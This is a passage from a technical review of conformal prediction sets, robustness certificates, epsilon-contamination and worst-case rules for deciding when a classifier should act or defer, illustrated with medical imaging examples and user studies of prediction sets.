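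*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) extends the single-copy approach from prediction sets to robustness certificates that take less computation. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) changes what the model scores. If the score ignores everything an attacker can alter, the attack cannot change the set, and the ordinary guarantee holds without a higher threshold. This suits network traffic better than photographs, because an attacker can change any pixel in a photograph but may be unable to control some traffic features.

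### One statement about uncertainty and robustness

These sets combine the two kinds of measure more fully than an averaged score or a combined ranking does, and nobody has to decide how many points of calibration are worth a point of robustness. The size of the set measures uncertainty, and the size of the ball is how much robustness the user demands. Both are part of a single guarantee that the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time, even if an attacker changes each image by up to 0.25.

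However, a set may contain three answers because the model is uncertain, or only because the user demanded a lot of robustness. Computing the ordinary set as well shows how many answers the robustness requirement added. Suppose the probabilities for the two patients are averages over noisy copies, and the cut-off falls from 0.25 to 0.12 to allow for an attack. The first patient's set still contains two diagnoses, but the second patient's grows from one to three.

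This happens even though the second patient's top diagnosis has the larger lead and is harder to overturn, because a robust set has to include any diagnosis that might have been in the ordinary set before an attacker tampered with the image. A diagnosis now at 0.2 could have been above 0.25 before the attack.

### What the coverage figure leaves open

The guarantee applies only within the ball, whose size the user has to choose without knowing the real shift or attack. The kind of ball also matters, because robustness to small input changes has not yet been linked to robustness to distribution shift, as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge.

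Coverage is also an average over possible held-out samples. With 200 held-out cases and a target of 90%, actual coverage has a standard deviation of about two percentage points across samples, even without a shift. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* shows how to raise the calibration level so that the guarantee holds, with high probability, for the sample a user has.

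The guarantee is still an average over patients. If a ninth of them have a rare disease and their sets contain the right answer only half the time, 95% coverage for everyone else brings overall coverage to 90%. Coverage can also vary with set size. Suppose half the sets contain one answer and are right 80% of the time, while the other half contain every possible answer and so are always right. Overall coverage is again 90%, but a doctor who acted only on the single-answer sets would be wrong in one case out of five.

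On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that large sets were not making up for low coverage in small ones, since sets with at most five or ten classes still had more than 90% coverage. But few sets were small enough to give a single answer. With an older network and protection against attacks of size only 0.06, the average set contained 14 classes, and just 14% of the sets contained at most one.

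## Deciding whether to act on a prediction or defer it

A 5% chance of error may be acceptable when a model sorts holiday photographs, but not when it decides who needs a biopsy. The measures described so far don't account for the harm a mistake would do. Once a user assigns a number to that harm, they can use uncertainty and robustness together to compare the loss from acting on a prediction with the loss from deferring it. The user still has to judge how wrong the model might be, and a single loss figure doesn't show how to handle a deferred case.

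### The break-even tolerance of a decision

Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction causes a loss of 100, acting on a correct one causes no loss, and deferring causes a loss of 10. If the estimated chance of error is 5%, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so acting is better. Deferring is better when the chance of error exceeds 10%, which is the loss from deferring divided by the loss from acting on a wrong prediction.

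The 5% is only an estimate. Epsilon-contamination allows for it to be wrong by mixing the learned distribution with any other distribution, which gets weight ε. In the worst case, the other distribution makes the prediction wrong every time. The expected loss from acting is then

(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 100

This reaches 10 at ε = 5/95, or about 0.053. More generally, let u be the estimated chance of error and t the chance at which deferral becomes better. The two options tie when u + ε(1 − u) = t, so

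break-even ε = (t − u) / (1 − u)

This is the tolerance of the decision to act, which can be far smaller than the tolerance of the label. With two classes, the same contamination of the class probabilities cannot change a label with 95% confidence until ε reaches 0.9/1.9 = 0.474. At ε = 0.2 the label still cannot change, but the worst-case loss from acting is 24, more than twice the loss from deferring. The two tolerances are equal only if the loss from deferring is exactly half the loss from an error. A missed cancer is usually far worse than two second opinions, so in medicine acting can stop being justified at a much smaller ε than it takes to change the label.

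If ε is the same for every case, the worst-case rule is just a stricter uncertainty threshold. With ε = 0.03, for example, the user should act when the estimated chance of error is below 7.2% instead of 10%, and the order of the cases stays the same. Robustness changes the order only when ε or the costs differ between cases. A hospital might allow for more model error on images from a new scanner:

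| Case | Estimated chance of error | ε | Expected loss | Worst-case loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 5% | 0.02 | 5 | 6.9 | act |
| Old scanner | 8% | 0.02 | 8 | 9.8 | act |
| New scanner | 5% | 0.10 | 5 | 14.5 | defer |

A rule based on uncertainty alone would defer the second case before the third.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

With ε = 0, the rule minimises expected loss, the standard approach in decision theory. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, treats deferral as one more action with its own payoff. A designer can set that payoff to a fixed penalty, as above, or to the result that the doctor or larger model eventually achieves. Simeone also proves that if all of a model's class probabilities are calibrated, acting as if they were true gives the best average result available to anyone who sees only those probabilities.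 That result may still be poor, because calibrated probabilities can be uninformative.

For a single decision, calibration matters only near the break-even point. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a player who can keep $20 or give it up to open a box containing either $100 or nothing. An AI reports its confidence that the box is full. The break-even confidence is 20%, because a 20% chance of $100 is worth $20 on average. The paper gives 25% because it counts a win as $80, but its point holds at either figure. If the AI reports 90% when the true probability is 70%, the player still correctly opens the box, while a much smaller error near the break-even point can lead to the wrong choice.

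Showing that severe errors are rare enough takes a lot of data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds prediction sets aimed at severe errors in clinical actions. For all patients together, it certified an error limit of 5% in two of three medical imaging settings, but it could not certify a limit of 1% in any. There were too few severe cases to do so even if the method had made no errors. When no errors are observed, it takes 59 cases to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Testing several claims at once raises both numbers.

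Worst-case rules have a long history in economics. One example uses two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if red has less than a 50% chance, black has more. But the preference makes sense for someone who thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and who judges each bet by its lowest expected value. For that person, a bet on either colour that pays $100 if it wins is worth $50 with the first urn and only $30 with the second.

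Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proved that people choose by the lowest expected utility over some set of distributions exactly when their preferences meet five conditions. One is uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. With the second urn, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on guarantees a 50% chance of winning. Another is that mixing both options with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one is preferred. The theorem shows that a person can be both cautious and consistent, but it derives the set of distributions from the person's preferences, so it doesn't show what value of ε would suit a particular model and hospital.

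In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice objectively rational if it is better under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if it is better only when each option is judged by its worst case. When deferral has a fixed cost, the worst-case rule recommends acting only if acting is better under every distribution, but it can recommend deferring when deferral is better under only some of them. With a 5% estimated chance of error and ε = 0.06, the loss from acting could range from 4.7 to 10.7, so deferral may or may not be better. With a 20% chance of error, the range is 18.8 to 24.8, and deferral is better throughout.

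### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for decisions with very little information. The user starts with the largest acceptable loss, rather than with ε, and calculates how wrong the model could be before the loss exceeds that limit. In the first example, an acceptable loss of 10 gives the break-even ε of 0.053.

The best option can depend on how much loss the user accepts. Suppose a milder treatment has an expected loss of 7 and a maximum loss of 30. Its worst-case loss is 7 + 23ε, compared with 5 + 95ε for acting on the prediction. If the user accepts a loss of up to 10, the milder treatment is more robust, because its worst-case loss stays within that limit up to an ε of about 0.13, compared with about 0.053 for acting on the prediction. If the user accepts a loss of only 6, the milder treatment exceeds the limit even when ε is 0, while acting on the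 prediction stays within it up to an ε of about 0.01.

Moshe Sniedovich, the best-known critic of info-gap theory, argues that it is a worst-case method under another name and that it examines only values near an estimate that may be badly wrong. Ben-Haim replies that his method looks for an outcome that is good enough, not for the best worst case. This answers the first objection better than the second. In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical scans, the share of wrong flags rose from 10% to 70%, which corresponds to an ε of 0.67, so knowing that a decision tolerates an ε of 0.05 would not have protected against the change.

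### When the input may be wrong

The same reasoning applies when the model is fixed but its input may be wrong. In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026), the user states how far certain inputs could vary, and the method scores each option by its worst result within that range. In one example, the user is a clinician who knows how much cholesterol readings realistically vary.

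Suppose treatment A has an expected benefit of 90 at the measured cholesterol level, but only 40 at one end of the range. Treatment B has a benefit of 80 at the measured level and at least 75 everywhere in the range. A is better if the reading is exact, and B is better in the worst case.

The model has to estimate these benefits from data, so they are uncertain. Harikumar and colleagues compute the probability that each treatment has the best worst case, given the data so far. If B has the best worst case in 70% of the models that fit the data, weighted by their plausibility, this probability is 70% for B. Their method then looks for the past patients whose outcomes would help most in determining which treatment has the best worst case. A method that ignores the range could instead collect data until it was almost certain that A was better, but the decision would still depend on an exact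 cholesterol reading. Harikumar and colleagues call such decisions confident yet fragile.

Researchers compared their method with five others in a simulation with three options, varying the inputs of 500 test cases. Their method did best on the average result, the worst result and the average of the worst tenth of results. But the simulation suited the method, because one option's benefit varied smoothly with the input while the benefits of the other two varied irregularly.

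### Too much caution

The main objection to worst-case rules is that they are too cautious. If 1,000 cases each really have a 5% chance of error and the user sets ε to 0.06, the rule defers all of them, for a total loss of 10,000. Acting on them would have led to a loss of about 5,000. If ε is 0.1 or more, the rule defers every case, even when the model reports no chance of error. Harikumar and colleagues prove that widening the range of possible inputs can never improve an option's worst case, so trying to be safe against everything leads to very poor guarantees.

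Much of this caution arguably comes from epsilon-contamination, which allows errors where the model predicted none. Simeone describes an alternative in which no outcome can be more than a fixed number of times as likely as the model estimates. Under this limit, the worst-case expected loss equals the average loss over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, a measure that banks and insurers use to estimate how much they could lose in a bad year.

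The two sets give different results for very confident predictions. Under one set, deferring a prediction with a 5% chance of error becomes better once errors could be more than twice as common as estimated. For a prediction with a 0.1% chance of error, they would have to be more than 100 times as common. Under the other, epsilon-contamination, the same increase in confidence raises the break-even ε only from 0.053 to 0.099. A hospital can therefore use the less cautious set if it expects familiar mistakes to become more frequent, but should keep epsilon-contamination if it is worried about a kind of mistake the model has never made.

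### Who sets epsilon

It is also unclear who should choose ε and on what basis. Simeone gives a formula that replaces this judgment with a calculation from the amount of data. It uses a total variation limit, under which the chance of error can rise by at most r. With k possible outcomes and n labelled cases, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ if

r = √((k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

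For two outcomes and δ = 0.05, r is 0.148 with 100 cases and 0.047 with 1,000. If the observed error rate is 5%, the true rate could be as high as 19.8% with 100 cases, so the user should defer. With 1,000 cases, it could be only as high as 9.7%, so the user can act. About 880 cases are enough to act.

This works well when the problem is a shortage of data, but the formula requires cases that look the same to the decision maker and come from the population where the model will be used.

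Experts can set the range when they know the measuring instrument. A clinic can measure the same patients several times and see how much the readings vary, but it cannot find out in a similar way how much a future population will differ. Harikumar and colleagues warn that too narrow a range makes decisions look safer than they are.

Another option is to report the break-even value without specifying ε. In the first example, the user has to judge whether more than one case in 19 could be of a kind the model always gets wrong. This question is easier to discuss than an abstract ε, and sometimes the answer is obvious. When it isn't, the hospital needs its own labelled cases, which Maganti's deferral rule for retinal images also requires.

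### One score or two thresholds

Worst-case loss merges uncertainty and robustness into one score. The alternative is to set a separate threshold for each and defer any case that fails either one, but this can lead to poor decisions. Suppose a user defers cases with a chance of error above 8% or an ε above 0.05. The user would defer a case with a 0.5% chance of error and an ε of 0.06, but act on one with a 7.9% chance of error and an ε of 0.049, even though the worst-case loss is only 6.5 for the first and 12.4 for the second. Using the merged score gets both decisions right, because very low uncertainty can make up for a slightly higher ε.

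But a merged score is a poor guide to what to do next. Suppose one nodule is measured exactly, but 20% of nodules like it have a different diagnosis from the one predicted. Another nodule's measurement is close to a cut-off, and the prediction is wrong only if the true size is on the other side, which has a 20% chance. Acting on either prediction has an expected loss of 20, so a rule based on loss alone sends both cases to a specialist, and the two referrals have a total loss of 20.

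Suppose that an exact repeat measurement costs 1 and a laboratory test that settles the diagnosis costs 5. The repeat measurement resolves the second case but doesn't help with the first, which needs the laboratory test. Choosing the right one for each case costs 6 in total, compared with 10 for sending both to the laboratory.

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, list three reasons to reject a prediction: the model has made an ordinary mistake, the input is unlike anything in training, or someone has forged or altered the input. Simeone similarly separates a change in how common each condition is from a change in how the evidence relates to it, as when a hospital replaces its scanner. The separate measures give some idea of which problem is present:

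| Pattern | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty, large robustness radius | The input lacks the information needed | A different kind of test |
| Low uncertainty, small robustness radius | The input is close to a cut-off, or someone has altered it | Measure again, or fetch the original file |
| Strong disagreement within an ensemble | The input is unlike the training data | A specialist now, and more labelled cases later |

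These are only clues, because an attacker who pushes an image far past the decision boundary can produce both low uncertainty and a large radius. A case that passes every test may therefore still need a check on where the file came from.

A prediction set can point to the next step more directly than a single uncertainty score because it shows what the model is uncertain about. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a breast cancer patient whose set contained three answers that differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. This showed that the patient needed a further laboratory test for HER2 before treatment. Across four cancer classification tasks, the sets contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's single best prediction was wrong.

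A merged score may be enough for a fully automatic system. Khokhar and colleagues built a monitor that combines many uncertainty measures into a single decision to accept or reject. They aim to turn wrong outputs into missing outputs, which are easier for the rest of the system to handle. For example, a self-driving car can slow down whenever its classifier gives no answer, regardless of the reason.

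In tests on 35 datasets, the monitor reportedly rejected a large share of wrong predictions, and in some cases all of them. But a monitor that rejected every prediction would also catch every error, so these results have to be read together with the share of correct predictions that the tested monitor rejected.

### Unified uncertainty calibration

Many classifiers reject an input if epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold, and otherwise predict the most likely class. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, call this rule "reject-or-classify" and find three faults with it. The decision to reject doesn't depend on how far the top class's score exceeds the others. The rule assigns complete confidence to every decision to reject or accept, so its confidence is badly calibrated. The epistemic measure may also be on a different scale from the class scores.

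Their method treats rejection as an extra class:

1. Compute the epistemic uncertainty of each case in a held-out set of familiar data.
2. Relabel the 5% of cases with the highest values as "reject".
3. Fit a curve that turns epistemic uncertainty into a logit for the "reject" class.
4. For a new input, convert all the logits into probabilities together, including the one for "reject".

Suppose two inputs both have a "reject" logit of 2. The first has class logits of 3 and 0, which give probabilities of 71% and 4% for the two classes and 26% for rejection. The second has class logits of 1 and 0.5, which give 23%, 14% and 63%. The method accepts the first input and rejects the second, although both have the same epistemic uncertainty and the old rule would have treated them alike.

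Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz compared the two rules using ImageNet classifiers and four epistemic measures. On five sets of images that belong to none of the known classes, the new rule lowered the error rate in 18 of 20 comparisons, by up to 7.4 percentage points. On three sets of shifted images from known classes, it raised the error rate in 9 of 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1 percentage point. Calibration improved in most of the tests.

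The small losses under shift may matter less than they seem. The test counts rejecting an image from a known class as an error, just like mislabeling it, and the published error rates don't separate the two. With the costs used above, 10 for an unnecessary deferral and 100 for a wrong label, a rule that swapped a few wrong labels for a few more rejections would be an improvement.

The method also partly avoids the drawback of merging, because its output still distinguishes inputs that are hard to classify from unfamiliar ones. A hard input might get probabilities of 40% and 60% for two classes and 0% for rejection, while an unfamiliar one might get 10%, 0% and 90%. A user can decide whether to act based on the combined probabilities, then use their pattern to choose a remedy.

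The method combines two kinds of uncertainty but includes no measure of robustness. A robustness measure could replace the measure of epistemic uncertainty, but a tolerance that depends only on the class probabilities would add nothing, because the class logits already contain that information. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz expect adversarial inputs to remain a problem because these inputs exploit features that the model doesn't represent.

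### When doctors take the deferred cases

The person who takes over a deferred case can also be wrong, which adds to the fixed cost of deferral used so far. If a doctor's time costs 10, an error costs 100, and the doctor gets 8% of such cases wrong, deferral costs 10 + 0.08 × 100 = 18. The break-even chance of error for the model then rises from 10% to 18%, and the break-even ε for a prediction with a 5% chance of error rises from 0.053 to 0.137.

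Unusual cases may mislead the doctor as well as the model. At ε = 0.2, the worst-case loss from acting is 24, so deferring, with a loss of 18, looks better. But if the same contamination also makes the doctor wrong, the worst-case loss from deferring is 36.4, and acting is better. Doubt about the model is therefore a reason to defer only if the doctor handles the cases causing that doubt better than the model does.

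Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, used doctors' real assessments to measure errors when a model defers uncertain cases. For each uncertainty threshold, they added the model's errors on the cases it kept to the doctors' errors on the rest. The cases were ultrasound examinations of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. About 14 of the 66 participating doctors assessed each examination, and laboratory analysis of the tissue provided the correct answers.

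The doctors also made more errors when the model was uncertain, but they did better than the model on the cases where it was least certain. Every combination of model and doctors outperformed either alone. With ultrasound devices that were not in the training data, the combination's F1 score was about 4% higher than that of either alone, and the doctors had to assess only a quarter of the cases.

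Deferring more cases to the doctors helped only up to a point. Beyond it, the doctors were taking cases that the model handled better, and the combined results got worse. On familiar data, one model worked best when it deferred 5% of the cases and another when it deferred 40%. The best share was larger at unseen hospitals and with unseen devices. Konuk and colleagues therefore warn that a threshold chosen on the original data may not suit a new hospital, which has to collect its own data.

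These results are probably somewhat optimistic. For each model, Konuk and colleagues reported the uncertainty measure that gave the lowest combined error at any threshold, but a hospital would have to choose the measure and the threshold in advance. The doctors also assessed the cases independently of the deferral system. A doctor who receives only cases with high model uncertainty may work more carefully, or may get tired sooner.

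### When people see prediction sets

A person can also make the decision using the model's output. In theory, prediction sets suit people who want protection against bad outcomes. Simeone shows that someone who wants the lowest limit on loss that holds with a given probability can use a well-designed prediction set and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss within it. With the losses used above, this means acting when the set contains one answer and deferring when it contains more.

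The limit applies to how often large losses occur, not to their size. If single-answer sets are right only 80% of the time, acting on them has an expected loss of 20, twice the loss from deferring. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that such worst-case reasoning may not match what users need. A set also doesn't show which of its answers is most credible. The paper adds that seeing uncertainty can prompt a doctor to gather more evidence, an effect that comparing final answers might not capture.

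Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested how people use these sets. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help from a model. The other groups saw the model's top prediction with its confidence, its top ten predictions with their confidence, or a prediction set designed for 95% coverage. Most of the photographs had severe blur, snow or frost added.

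Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top prediction, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets. The display mattered much more for corrupted photographs that the model found hard:

| Average size of the prediction set | No help | Top prediction | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

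In both groups of photographs, people who saw only the model's top prediction did worse than people who had no help. Prediction sets avoided this harm, but for the photographs with the largest sets they were no better than no help. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may be best to withhold predictions in such cases. This would be a form of deferral based on the size of the set.

Even with sets, the best display for these hard photographs, people found the right label only about half the time, although nine out of ten sets contained it. On corrupted photographs that were easy for the model, sets gave the lowest accuracy of the three displays, 79.5% compared with 89.6% for the top prediction. A user could switch between displays if they knew which photographs were easy for the model, but Zhang and colleagues sorted the photographs using the correct labels, which a user wouldn't have.

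People also misjudged how much the displays helped. When asked what they would pay to use the same display again, they offered about $1.70 to $1.84 on average, roughly twice what it had added to their earnings. They offered slightly less for prediction sets than for the top ten, although the sets had helped more.

The experiment was a favourable test for prediction sets in one respect, because the sets still usually contained the right answer after the corruption made them larger. Zhang and colleagues note that people might do worse with sets that often leave out the right answer, and they suggest testing deliberate attacks in future work. They also describe an earlier study by Straitouri and Rodriguez, which found that people were more accurate when they could choose only from the prediction set, as long as the model was well calibrated. If an attack removed the right answer from the set,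 people restricted in this way could not choose correctly.

Neither Konuk and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues gave people a robustness measure, so their results can't show whether seeing both measures leads to better decisions than seeing uncertainty alone. A direct experiment could use pairs of cases with the same confidence but different robustness radii, and show the radius to only half the participants. Participants would also need to be able to repeat a measurement or order another test, because the radius should help most in choosing a remedy.
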